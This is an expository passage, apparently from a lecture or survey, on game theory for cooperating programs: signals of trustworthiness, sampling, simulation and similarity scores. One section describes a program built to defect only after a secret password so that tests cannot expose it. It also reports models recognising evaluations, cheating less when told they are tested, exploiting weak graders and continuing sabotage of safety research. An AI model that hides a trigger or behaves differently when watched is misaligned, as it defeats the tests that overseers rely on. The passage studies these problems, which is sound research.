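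Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to rely on pretence. They would sometimes fail to hide their real intentions while negotiating, so on balance they do better by being trustworthy. The lecture's claim is more guarded. According to it, pretence can be the rational policy in some circumstances, but no one has shown that it always is.

In the running dilemma, honesty beats pretence among conditional cooperators if a pretender passes as a cooperator less than half as often as a real one does. The reply amounts to a claim that pretenders pass this rarely. That may be true of people who blush and hesitate, but it is much less obvious for software whose developer can rerun the test in private and keep adjusting the program until it passes. Gauthier expects cooperators to get better at recognising one another and at making their own disposition known, but pretenders also have a reason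 to get better at passing.

Parfit has a further objection, which would apply even if nobody could fake a disposition. He argues that Gauthier shows at most that trustworthiness benefits us while we are *negotiating* agreements. When the time comes to keep an agreement, we might do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break it. Similarly, testing a program shows only what it was like when tested, so even a perfectly accurate test is useless if the principal can swap the program before it acts.

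Parfit also denies that a useful disposition makes the acts it leads to rational. In one example, two people live on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb in order to enslave the other, so the other acquires a disposition to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it would be rational to ignore the threat and die, because it had been reasonable to acquire the disposition. After Gauthier revised his view to avoid this result, Parfit changed the example so that the revised view led to the same result.

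This is a serious problem for Gauthier's theory of morality, which requires keeping a promise to be rational in itself. It matters less for program games, because a principal only has to decide which program to submit, and the program then carries out its instructions whether or not the resulting move is rational.

### Why cooperators and defectors may coexist

The economist Robert Frank addressed the problem of pretence in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* (1987). In Frank's model, everyone gives off a signal of honesty. Honest people's signals are stronger on average, but their range overlaps with that of dishonest people, so a middling signal could come from either type. People see a potential partner's signal before deciding whether to deal with them.

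In an example with the running payoffs, cooperators look trustworthy half the time and doubtful the other half, while defectors look doubtful half the time and untrustworthy the other half. Anyone can decline a deal, and both sides then get 1. The chance that a doubtful-looking partner is a cooperator equals the share *r* of cooperators in the population, so dealing with such a partner gives 2*r* on average. This is better than declining only if *r* is above one half.

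If 40% of the agents are cooperators, the cooperators deal only with partners who look trustworthy. They earn 1.1 on average, while defectors earn 1 because nobody will deal with them. If 60% are cooperators, they also accept doubtful partners and earn 1.4, but defectors earn 1.6. If the more successful type spreads, the population settles at about half cooperators and half defectors.

Careful checking can produce the same pattern when it reduces a cooperator's payoff. Suppose a cooperator can give up 0.5 to be sure of dealing with another cooperator, which leaves 1.5. A cooperator who skips the check earns 2*r* on average, so checking is worthwhile only while cooperators make up less than three quarters of the population. Below that level, all cooperators check, and defectors are left with one another and earn 1. Above it, nobody checks, and defectors earn 1 more than cooperators. The population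 settles at three quarters, where neither type has an advantage because some cooperators check and others don't.

Defectors survive in these examples because cooperators become less selective as they become more common. Conditional's test is fixed, so it produces a tipping point rather than a stable mixture. With *h* = 0.9 and *l* = 0.4, cooperators take over if they start above 80% of the population and die out if they start below that.

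The first example also depends on defectors never producing the reading "trustworthy". This lets cooperators find safe partners however rare cooperators are. If defectors produced that reading even a quarter as often as cooperators do, then once cooperators fell below a fifth of the population, no reading would justify a deal and cooperators could not recover.

### When a plan may leak

Gauthier and Frank assume that others can detect what kind of agent someone is. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, assume that others may find out what an agent is about to do. In their opening example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain and greatly harms the target. Each firm first discusses its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. If a firm learns that the other plans to sue, it sues too.

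Neither firm sues if the chance of a leak, multiplied by the harm from being sued, is greater than the gain from suing. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a player loses 2 if the other defects and gains 1 by defecting, so the chance of a leak has to exceed one half. This matches the earlier condition for a test that never fails a cooperator.

In standard game theory, the test is whether a player could gain by switching moves while everyone else's move stays the same. Halpern and Pass instead use the player's *counterfactual belief*, meaning what the player thinks the others would do if it switched. They chose not to model the leaks themselves, because a firm that reacts to a leak forms a new plan, which may also leak, and these reactions could continue indefinitely.

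They then ask which moves remain possible if everyone is rational, everyone believes that the others would still be rational after such a switch, and so on without limit. A move is ruled out if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can yield as much as 2 and defecting as little as 1, so cooperation survives. Defection survives too, since it can yield 3. If players believe instead that the others would not react to a switch, the usual analysis applies and only defection survives.

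Translucency in this sense makes cooperation reasonable without making it likely, and its effect depends on what each player believes about leaks. A firm that discovers its boardroom is secure no longer has a reason to cooperate. The leak also has to come out before the other side commits itself, so an agent that forms its plan at the last moment reveals nothing in time to matter.

### When a little noise destroys commitment

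So far, cooperation has survived a good deal of error in the signal. The economist Kyle Bagwell found much less room for error in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), which studies a leader who moves first and a follower who sees that move imperfectly. In the example below, two firms choose how much to produce. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
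|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader produces a moderate amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader produces a lot, the follower's best response is to produce little, and the leader gets 5. If the follower sees nothing, the leader does better by producing a moderate amount, whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also produces a moderate amount, so both get 4, which is 1 less for the leader than when its choice is seen.

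If the follower misreads the leader's choice even 1% of the time, there is no equilibrium in which the leader always produces a lot. In such an equilibrium, the follower would expect the leader to produce a lot, so it would treat a reading of "moderate" as an error and still produce little. The leader could then get 6 by switching to moderate production. The only pure equilibrium is the same as when the follower observes nothing, and both get 4. The argument also holds for an error rate of one in a million, as long as either choice can produce either reading.

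Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this depends on looking only at pure equilibria. If the players may randomise, there is also an equilibrium close to the original outcome. In the example, the leader produces a lot 99% of the time and a moderate amount 1% of the time. A reading of "moderate" is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is indifferent after seeing it. It can respond by producing little about 49% of the time, which is just enough to make the leader indifferent too. The leader earns 4.99, only slightly less than it would without the noise.

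The leader's occasional lapses give the follower a reason to pay attention to what it sees. Real uncertainty about the leader would have a similar effect. A follower who meets strangers from a mixed population like Gauthier's doesn't know in advance what they will do, so it can learn something from a reading.

Bagwell's follower ignores a bad reading because it recalculates its best response after seeing the reading, which a program with a response fixed beforehand doesn't do. If the follower had to produce little after a reading of "a lot" and a moderate amount after any other reading, the leader would earn 4.98 by producing a lot and 4.02 by producing a moderate amount, so it would honour its commitment despite the noise.

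Conditional has a fixed response of this kind, which is why it could tolerate a test that passed 40% of defectors. An agent that chose its best move after each reading would be no use in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it would always defect. Defecting after a fail adds 1 to Conditional's payoff, even when the fail is a false alarm, so this part of the rule is easier to follow than cooperating after a pass, which always lowers the payoff by 1. Conditional's principal accepts that loss only because a program without the rule would pass the other side's test less often.

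## Sampled outputs and simulation

An agent can test another by giving it the same choice several times before the real interaction and counting how often it defects. Anyone who can query a deployed model can run this test. The strength of the evidence depends on how many answers the tester collects and on whether the other agent would act the same way when its choice has consequences.

### How many answers a tester needs

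Suppose an agent gains 20 by trusting another agent that cooperates and loses 100 by trusting one that defects. Trusting then produces an average gain only if the other agent cooperates more than 100/120 of the time, or about 83.3%. An agent that cooperates at this rate gives 16 cooperative answers in a row 5.4% of the time, and 17 in a row 4.5% of the time. A tester who sees 17 cooperative answers in a row can therefore reject a cooperation rate of 83.3% or lower at the 5% level.

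Rarer defections take more answers to rule out. At 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 clean answers to reject a defection rate of 1% or higher, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean answers rule out defection rates above about 3/*n*. If one of the answers is a defection, the tester needs 473 answers in total.

The tester also has to see every answer. Otherwise, a principal could run the 17-question test in private and publish only a run with no defections. An agent that defects one time in six will produce such a run in about 22 attempts on average.

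Deterring defection can take far fewer samples than measuring it. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can query its opponent once and then copy the answer. If the opponent defects with probability *d* in both the query and the real game, it gains *d* on average from defecting but loses 2*d* on average from being copied, so it does best by never defecting.

Player 1 needs more samples when player 2 has more to gain from being greedy. In one game that Cooper and colleagues analyse, player 1 can keep 3 or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to 6. Player 2 can then keep all 6, or return 4 and keep 2. If player 1 sends the money after seeing one fair sample of player 2's answer, player 2 does best by being greedy a quarter of the time, which earns it 2.25 on average instead of 2. If player 1 requires two fair samples, player 2 does best by always being fair.

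### When an agent can recognise a test

These calculations assume that the other agent's answers come from the same distribution as its real move. That assumption fails if the agent is a program that cooperates whenever it recognises a test and defects otherwise.

If a program that defects only in the real interaction misclassifies a test as real 1% of the time, independently each time, 299 tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it never misclassifies a test, no number of tests will expose it. A principal can ensure this by making the program defect only after an input that no tester can supply, such as a password that only the principal knows. The program then has undetectable deviations with respect to any set of queries a tester can make.

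A language model can tell a test from a real interaction without a password if it can pick up on other clues. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*, and developers now measure it in their own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

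An investigator examined each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then rated the findings to produce these scores. A score of 6 or higher means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

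The 43% also comes entirely from tests, so it doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real interactions. If the model also took 43% of real conversations for tests, its suspicions wouldn't help it deceive a tester. A future partner would need to know both rates.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a single task designed to offer an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A tester who included such a line in every prompt would therefore have measured a cheating rate for Fable 5.2 about a fifth as high as the rate without it, and the rate in real use could differ from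 both.

Across a larger set of tasks with planted temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with unintended flaws it could exploit. The tentative conclusion was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. This work took a few days, but if the conclusion holds up, a partner who had sampled only the tasks with planted temptations would have overrated Fable 5.2.

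A model's suspicion that it is being tested is easier to deal with when it appears in the output, because testers can at least set those answers aside. Anthropic reported that this suspicion appears significantly more often in Claude Sonnet 5's outputs than in those of earlier models.

Results can also depend on the situation a tester chooses, even without evidence that the model has recognised a test. The UK AI Security Institute found no model that sabotaged safety research unprompted. But when it tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt already under way, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The institute also cites increasing evaluation awareness as a reason for caution about its methods.

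### Learning the exact move

A tester who has a copy of the other agent's program can run it on the exact input it will receive in the real interaction. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to do this. They assumed that the simulated program either doesn't find out that it is in a simulation or can't react to that fact.

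Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, illustrate the idea with a trust game. Bob sends a robot to Alice with an investment opportunity. She can lend it $100,000 or walk out. If she lends the money, the robot can cooperate and split a profit of $40,000 with her, or defect and steal the loan. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

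| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob earns more from a defecting robot whenever Alice trusts it. She expects this and walks out, so both get 0.

Now suppose that Alice can pay 2 to simulate the robot and learn its exact move before she decides. She would then trust the robot if it is about to cooperate and walk out if it is about to defect. If she always simulated and Bob always cooperated, their payoffs would be 18 and 20, but this outcome is not stable. When Bob always cooperates, Alice can save 2 by trusting the robot without simulating it, and if she does that, Bob can earn 100 by defecting.

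The equilibrium is therefore a mixture. Bob submits a defecting robot 2% of the time. Blind trust then loses Alice an extra 100 in 2% of cases, which on average equals what she gives up to run a simulation, so she is willing to do either. She trusts blindly 20% of the time and simulates the other 80%. A defecting robot then earns Bob 100 one time in five, which averages out to the same 20 he gets from a cooperating robot. Alice earns 17.6 and Bob 20, so both are much better off than without simulation.

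Alice doesn't simulate more often when the cost of simulation falls. At a cost of 1, she still simulates 80% of the time, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but Bob now defects only 1% of the time. This mixed equilibrium exists up to a cost of about 16.7, where Alice's expected gain from the deal is zero. The bad outcome also remains possible at a cost of 2, because if Bob defects at least 90% of the time, simulating isn't worth the cost and Alice walks out without doing it.

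Kovařík and colleagues proved in the 2023 paper that simulation similarly creates an equilibrium better for both sides in nearly all games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. In other games, simulation can benefit only one side, or hurt both if their cooperation depends on privacy.

### Learning only the probabilities

To learn the exact move of a robot that makes random choices, Alice has to reproduce its randomness, for example by starting her copy from the same random seed. If the robot uses randomness that she can't predict, she can learn at most how likely it is to cooperate by simulating it. She could learn the same thing from an unlimited number of honest samples.

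In the trust game, this difference removes the whole benefit. If Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates, he could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice would still trust it after a simulation, because trusting it is worth 18.8 to her and walking out is worth nothing. Bob can keep lowering the rate for the same reason. When the robot cooperates with probability *p*, trusting it is worth 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) to Alice, which stays positive until *p* falls to 100/120, or about 83.3%.

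Alice has already paid 2 for her simulation when she decides whether to trust the robot, so the cost doesn't affect her choice. Bob therefore doesn't have to stop at 85%, where her gain from trusting would just cover that cost. He can go down to 83.3%, where he earns 33.3 from a trusting Alice instead of 20.

Bob then has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates more often than this, whether Alice simulates or trusts blindly. If he submits one that cooperates less often, she walks out after simulating it. Either way, she gets 0 from the interaction and loses 2 by simulating, so she never simulates. This leaves the original game, in which she walks out.

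Alice's difficulty comes from choosing whatever is best for her given what she learns. Suppose she instead used a program that ran the robot four times and trusted it only if it cooperated every time. Four runs provide much less information than the exact probabilities, yet Bob could not earn more than the 20 he gets by always cooperating, however often his robot defected. But Bob would have to know that her program follows this rule. If Alice makes the decision herself and knows that the robot cooperates 90% of the time, she gets 8 less by refusing to deal with it than by trusting it. Even with the program, if Bob's robot always cooperates and the runs reduce her payoff at all, she has a reason to switch to a program that trusts the robot without running it.

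Kovařík and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that the negative result extends to any game where the simulated robot sees the other player's move before choosing its own. In these games, learning the probabilities cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players, assuming the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both sides. The trust game is one of these games because the robot's choice matters only after Alice has lent the money.

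### The option of partial trust

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can partly trust the robot without the robot knowing. In the example, she secretly registers her business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. Each side then earns only 10 if the robot cooperates, but the robot can steal only 25 if it defects.

If Bob now lowers his robot's cooperation rate *p*, Alice will switch to partial trust long before she walks out. Full trust is worth 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) to her, and partial trust is worth 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*). These are equal when 10*p* = 75(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 75/85, or about 88.2%. At this rate, the robot earns Bob 29.4 under full trust but only 11.8 under partial trust, so he won't go any lower with a robot that he wants Alice to trust fully. Trusting this robot is worth 5.9 to her, which is enough to make a simulation worthwhile.

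In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates the robot she faces 31% of the time, then trusts it fully if it is the first kind and walks out if it is the second. When she doesn't simulate, she trusts partly. On average, she earns about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

Both sides gain, but Alice earns about a fifth of what she did when she could learn the exact move. The payoff she gives up to simulate must also be smaller, since she profits only if it is below about 4.8.

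The general theorem requires partial trust to offer Alice a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. Here, Alice risks 100 to gain 20 under full trust, and 25 to gain 10 under partial trust. If partial trust halved every payoff, Alice would never prefer it to both full trust and walking out, so Bob could again lower the probability of cooperation to 83.3%. Bob must also gain enough from full trust to want to keep it. And the robot must be unable to tell which kind of trust it has received, or it could cooperate under full trust and defect under partial trust.

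Learning the probabilities can also help when Alice has another reason to simulate. In a different class of games in the 2024 paper, the players can deal only if they choose the same venue. Alice can learn from a simulation where the robot will be, which may make simulating worthwhile even if the robot then cooperates only just often enough to earn her trust.

### Programs that simulate each other

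So far, only Alice has run a simulation. Two programs that run each other need a built-in way to stop.

In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program called εGroundedFairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's response to it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program that ran that simulation copies the move, as does each program above it, so both real programs cooperate. With ε at 5%, each chain of runs has an average length of 20.

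εGroundedFairBot copies each of its opponent's defections with probability 1 − ε. As with tit-for-tat and the continuation probability, defection in the running Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't pay as long as 1 − ε is at least one half.

The program needs no proof about the opponent's code, so in principle it works even against a large neural network that nobody can interpret. Unlike DupocBot, though, it has a small probability ε of being exploited by a program that always defects. If ε is 5%, the defecting program earns 1.1 on average instead of 1.

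With three players, if each program simulates both of the others, every simulation can start two more, and the number of simulations tends to grow without limit. With ε at 5%, the process finishes only about one time in 19. A program can instead simulate one of the others at random, which is enough in some games but not in all.

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which players 2 and 3 can each either give every player 3 or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them only by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. If player 1's program observes player 2 defecting in a simulation, it can't determine whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3, so it can't determine whom to punish.

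In one solution, each program randomly draws a round of an imaginary repeated game before it simulates anything. If it draws the first round, it moves immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs at every earlier round, giving them altered random numbers so that they act as though they were in those rounds. It then has a full history and can respond to whoever defected first. The simulations finish with probability one, and the average running time is finite if programs store their results instead of repeating simulations.

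The payoffs these programs can achieve depend on whether they share a source of random numbers. If they do, they can sustain any combination of payoffs that some joint plan could produce, provided each player gets more than their minimax payoff. This is very close to what Tennenholtz's programs achieve by comparing texts, but it doesn't require everyone to submit the same code.

Without shared randomness, agents cannot reach some cooperative outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless each of the other two hires a lawyer, in which case every pirate gets 9. If only one of them hires a lawyer, it has no effect.

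Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. It can arrange its random numbers so that it makes the same move every time another program simulates it in one run. The other two pirates then each independently see a defection at most three quarters of the time. So both hire a lawyer only about 56% of the time, often when the first pirate is cooperating. The first pirate averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

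The researchers prove that full cooperation among the pirates is impossible under this design and any other in which the programs use one another's code only by running it and draw their random numbers independently. The proof excludes programs that could punish others by not finishing. Letting programs read one another's code can therefore support outcomes that are impossible when they can only run it.

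The problem arises because the pirates have to punish together. It disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move, because then each player's punishment works whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma used as the running example has this form. In such games, programs with independent random numbers can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets more than their minimax payoff.

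### Recursive joint simulation

Two agents could also watch one simulation together. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that takes both agents' code, simulates their interaction and shows them the result before they act.

A single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that have watched the simulation know they are in the real interaction and that nobody will respond to what they do next, so they defect. Cooperating in the simulation therefore brings no reward.

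The outcome changes if the simulated agents have the same kind of device, as do the agents they simulate, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, the device has a small chance at each level, perhaps 1%, of not running the next simulation. An agent may then see a series of nested simulations, but it can't tell whether another pair of agents is watching it.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. With a 1% chance of refusal, an agent that has seen only cooperation is in the real interaction with probability 1%. If it defects there, it gains 1. If it defects in a simulation, the agents watching will defect in response, and so will everyone above them, which lowers the real payoff from 2 to 1. The agent cares only about the real payoff, so it does better to cooperate. This holds as long as the chance of a further simulation is at least one half.

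Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to a repeated game. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real interaction to the last. Only the last round counts, but the players never know which round that is. The chance of a further simulation therefore acts as the continuation probability, and any number of players can sustain the same outcomes as in the repeated game.

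Philosophers disagree about how an agent should assign probabilities to being one of several copies of itself, but two of the three main methods give the same answer here. Before acting, an agent sees how many simulations are below it, a number that differs for every copy in the chain. Its probability of being at each possible depth then matches the probability that a repeated game would continue for that many more rounds.

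The arrangement also has the drawbacks of repeated games. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and one agent can force unfair terms on the other, such as a right to defect whenever the number of simulations below them is a multiple of ten. If the number of simulations has a known limit, the standard argument for defection applies again, because an agent that sees the maximum number knows it is in the real interaction. Kovarik and colleagues still expect joint simulation to help in practice, since both sides would normally have to agree to use it.

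All of this depends on agents being unable to tell a simulation from reality. The paper describes a case where this is easy to achieve. Alice and Bob each want to give money to a charity if the other does too. Each authorises a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for them and gives her a program. Cecile runs the nested simulations on her computer. The programs receive only the results of the simulations below them and return an amount to donate, so if her computer is secure, neither program can tell which run decides the real donation.

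If the programs instead had to make the payments from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, they could look for clues in everything those accounts showed them. Cecile would have to build replicas of both banking systems that the programs couldn't tell apart from the real ones.

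## Similarity scores as a basis for cooperation

A *similarity score* is a single number for how alike two agents are in how they make a decision. It is a much simpler kind of evidence than a faithful simulation, which has to reproduce everything the other agent might notice. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but an agent using a similarity score could cooperate with any partner that is similar enough. The worry is that an agent could be slightly less cooperative than its partner and still count as similar enough.

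### The difference game

In the *difference game* of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each principal submits a *policy*, a rule that gives a move in the base game, or a probability for each move, for every possible reading of the score. The score measures difference, so lower readings mean more similar policies. Each policy's reading depends on both submitted policies and possibly on chance, and it is the only information the policy receives about its partner.

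The simplest useful policies cooperate if the reading is at or below a threshold and defect if it is above. A natural measure of the difference between two such policies is the gap between their thresholds. In the paper's main example, each agent sees this gap plus its own random error, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Cooperation is worth more here than in the running Prisoner's Dilemma. A player gets 3 if its partner cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself, so mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection still gives each 1.

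Suppose both principals submit a threshold of 1. The gap is 0 and the error never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate. Now one principal lowers its threshold by *d*, where *d* is at most one half. Both agents' readings rise by *d*, so the partner defects with probability *d*. The agent with the lowered threshold defects with probability 2*d*, because its readings have gone up by *d* and its threshold has come down by *d*. Its average payoff is

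3(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 3 − *d*

| Threshold lowered by | Own defection | Partner's defection | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Raising the threshold doesn't help an agent either. The agent would cooperate as before, but its partner would see a larger difference and defect more often. So it is an equilibrium for both agents to set their thresholds at 1.

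If the payoff for mutual cooperation is *G* instead of 3, and the payoff for defecting alone is *G* + 1, a principal that lowers its threshold by *d* gains 2*d* and loses *Gd*. Cooperation therefore requires *G* to be at least 2. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the running example is on the borderline, where a principal neither gains nor loses by lowering its threshold by up to one half.

This calculation avoids an old philosophical dispute about whether an agent should cooperate when it knows that it faces its own copy. Some philosophers think it should, because the copy will do the same. Others think it should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. In the difference game, the principals choose between policies, and their choice does affect what the other agent sees.

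### Why noise does not have to destroy cooperation

The error in this example is as large as the threshold, yet both agents always cooperate. A perfectly accurate score would make a threshold of 1 easier to exploit. A principal could submit a threshold of 0.4 against it. The gap of 0.6 would exceed the threshold of that principal's own agent, which would defect, but not the threshold of the partner, which would cooperate, so the principal would earn 4. With an exact score, cooperation between these policies is stable only if both require a perfect match. Random error makes the partner's response gradual, so even a small reduction in a principal's threshold makes the partner less likely to cooperate.

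The size of the error doesn't matter in this model. If the errors are a hundred times larger, principals can submit thresholds a hundred times larger, and every probability and payoff stays the same.

The equilibria depend on how the errors are distributed. If errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *G* is at least 2, there are two kinds of equilibrium. Either both thresholds are 0 or lower and the agents always defect, or the thresholds are equal and lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At a shared threshold of one half, the agents in the example each cooperate half the time and earn 2. Both principals would prefer a shared threshold of 1, but neither can bring that about alone.

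Now suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on 0. This is an example of single-peaked noise, where errors become less likely on either side of the most likely one. With such noise and *G* = 2, the two thresholds must again be equal, and they can't be higher than the most likely error. This is because a principal that lowers its threshold from above the peak moves it through a range where errors are more common, while its partner's threshold stays where they are rarer. For the bell curve, the agents therefore cooperate at most half the time and earn at most 1.5.

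That limit is strict because *G* = 2 is the borderline case. If *G* is 3, both principals can set thresholds 1.5 standard deviations above the centre, and their agents cooperate about 93% of the time. They can't reach 100%, because a bell curve has no upper limit. An agent could avoid ever defecting by mistake only by cooperating at every reading, and then any defector could exploit it.

### Which outcomes a score can support

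A score with only two values can support every outcome that reading the full code can. To support an agreed outcome, each principal submits a policy that plays its part of that outcome if the score is 0 and punishes the other player if the score is 1. The score is 0 if both have submitted exactly these policies, and 1 otherwise, so a principal that submits anything else gets at most its minimax payoff. No score can push players below that payoff in equilibrium, because each could submit a policy that ignores the score.

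This folk theorem allows scores that don't actually measure similarity. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, it covers an outcome in which the first agent always cooperates and the second cooperates two thirds of the time, so that the first earns 4/3 and the second 7/3. The score that supports this outcome assigns a difference of 0 to two different policies, but a difference of 1 to the first policy and a copy of itself.

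The paper's uniqueness theorem excludes such cases. It applies to threshold policies, including ones that randomise, under these conditions:

- The game looks the same to both players, and payoffs are additive, with a separate amount for each player's move, as in the running Prisoner's Dilemma.
- The score treats the players alike, so it doesn't matter which of them submits which policy or who reads the result.
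- Copies look most alike. No other policy is more likely than a policy's own copy to get a low reading against it.
- High readings are uninformative. Whatever a player wants to do, it can find a policy that does it and looks about as different from its partner as possible.

Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both of them. So if a best equilibrium exists, its payoffs are unique and fair. Worse equilibria, such as mutual defection, still exist.

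The lopsided outcome shows why, because the first principal, who earns 4/3, could instead submit a copy of the second principal's policy. Copies get readings at least as low as the original pair, so the second agent and its copy would each cooperate at least two thirds of the time and earn at least 5/3. Exploiting a partner is therefore difficult when the partner can copy the exploiter. The argument relies on policies cooperating more at low readings than at high ones, which the last condition guarantees in equilibrium.

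Without that condition, a player can use similarity as a threat. The paper gives an example with three moves, here called kind, selfish and vicious. Two policies count as similar if they have a move in common. The first player is selfish towards dissimilar partners and vicious towards similar ones. The second player's best reply is to always be kind, which gives it −2 and the first player 1, although both would get 0 if both were kind. If the second player were selfish too, it would count as similar and get −4.

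A different problem arises when a player's payoff isn't the sum of separate effects from each player's action. In another of the paper's examples, two players that both cooperate must also settle which of them gets 3 and which gets 1. If both insist on 3, both get 0. A score that shows only whether both policies are willing to cooperate can rule out defection, but it leaves two equally stable outcomes, one favouring each player.

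A small difference in how accurately two players recognise each other can make the outcome unfair. Suppose the first player always recognises a copy of itself, while the second mistakes a copy for something else 10% of the time. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the first then earns 1.8 and the second 2.1. The player with worse information does better because it sometimes defects by mistake while its partner still cooperates.

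### Alike in the wrong respects

All of these results assume that the score changes when a principal changes its policy. Real agents can be alike in many ways that are unrelated to whether they will cooperate. Two purchasing agents built on the same language model may write in the same style and give the same answers to chemistry questions, even if one has instructions to break any agreement that becomes inconvenient.

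A small change to the threshold example shows how much this matters. Suppose the reading rises by only *w* for each unit of difference between the thresholds, because most of the score compares irrelevant traits. Lowering a threshold by *d* now makes the partner defect with probability *wd* and the agent itself with probability (1 + *w*)*d*. Cooperation requires

*G* ≥ 1 + 1/*w*

When *w* = 1, this is the same as the earlier condition. When *w* = 0.1, the payoff from mutual cooperation must be at least 11. If that payoff is only 3, a principal can do better by lowering its threshold until its own agent always defects. The partner still cooperates 91% of the time, which gives the principal a payoff of 3.73. An insensitive score therefore undermines cooperation, though a noisy one does not necessarily do so.

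An imitator can exploit the same weakness deliberately by copying its partner's policy except at the readings they are likely to get. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* includes a model that allows this, because policies can respond to readings in any way. Suppose two agents always cooperate at a reading of 0, cooperate less often as the reading rises, and never cooperate above 2. Errors again lie between 0 and 1, so copies cooperate 75% of the time on average. The score is the average difference between the two agents' cooperation rates over all readings from 0 to some maximum.

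If the maximum is 2, these policies are in equilibrium when *G* is at least 5. Raising the maximum to 10 raises that threshold to 21, because most of the score then depends on readings that copies never get. With *G* = 5 and a maximum of 10, an imitator can defect at every reading it will actually get, match its partner at all others, and still have a measured difference of only about 0.07. Its partner then cooperates 71% of the time, and the imitator earns 4.57, compared with 4 for an honest copy.

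Comparing only part of the code has the same problem. Block and Levine suggest that a program could compare a random sample of the other program's lines with its own. But a principal may need to change just one line to turn a cooperator into a defector. If the program has 10,000 lines, a sample of 100 catches the change 1% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used as the running example, the sample would have to include half the program to make defection unprofitable.

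In the extreme case, the score doesn't cover the decisive action. Each principal then has undetectable deviations in the sense of Duclaux and colleagues, and a perfect similarity score supports no more cooperation than having no score.

### Recognising players of the same kind

The difference game has both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, and the theorems about it don't determine which one players will reach. Levine and Pesendorfer studied that question in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (1999), using a population whose members meet in pairs. Before moving, each member gets a signal about whether the other uses the same strategy. From time to time someone changes strategy, usually to the most successful one in use. Occasionally they copy someone at random instead, and much more rarely they try a strategy that nobody is using.

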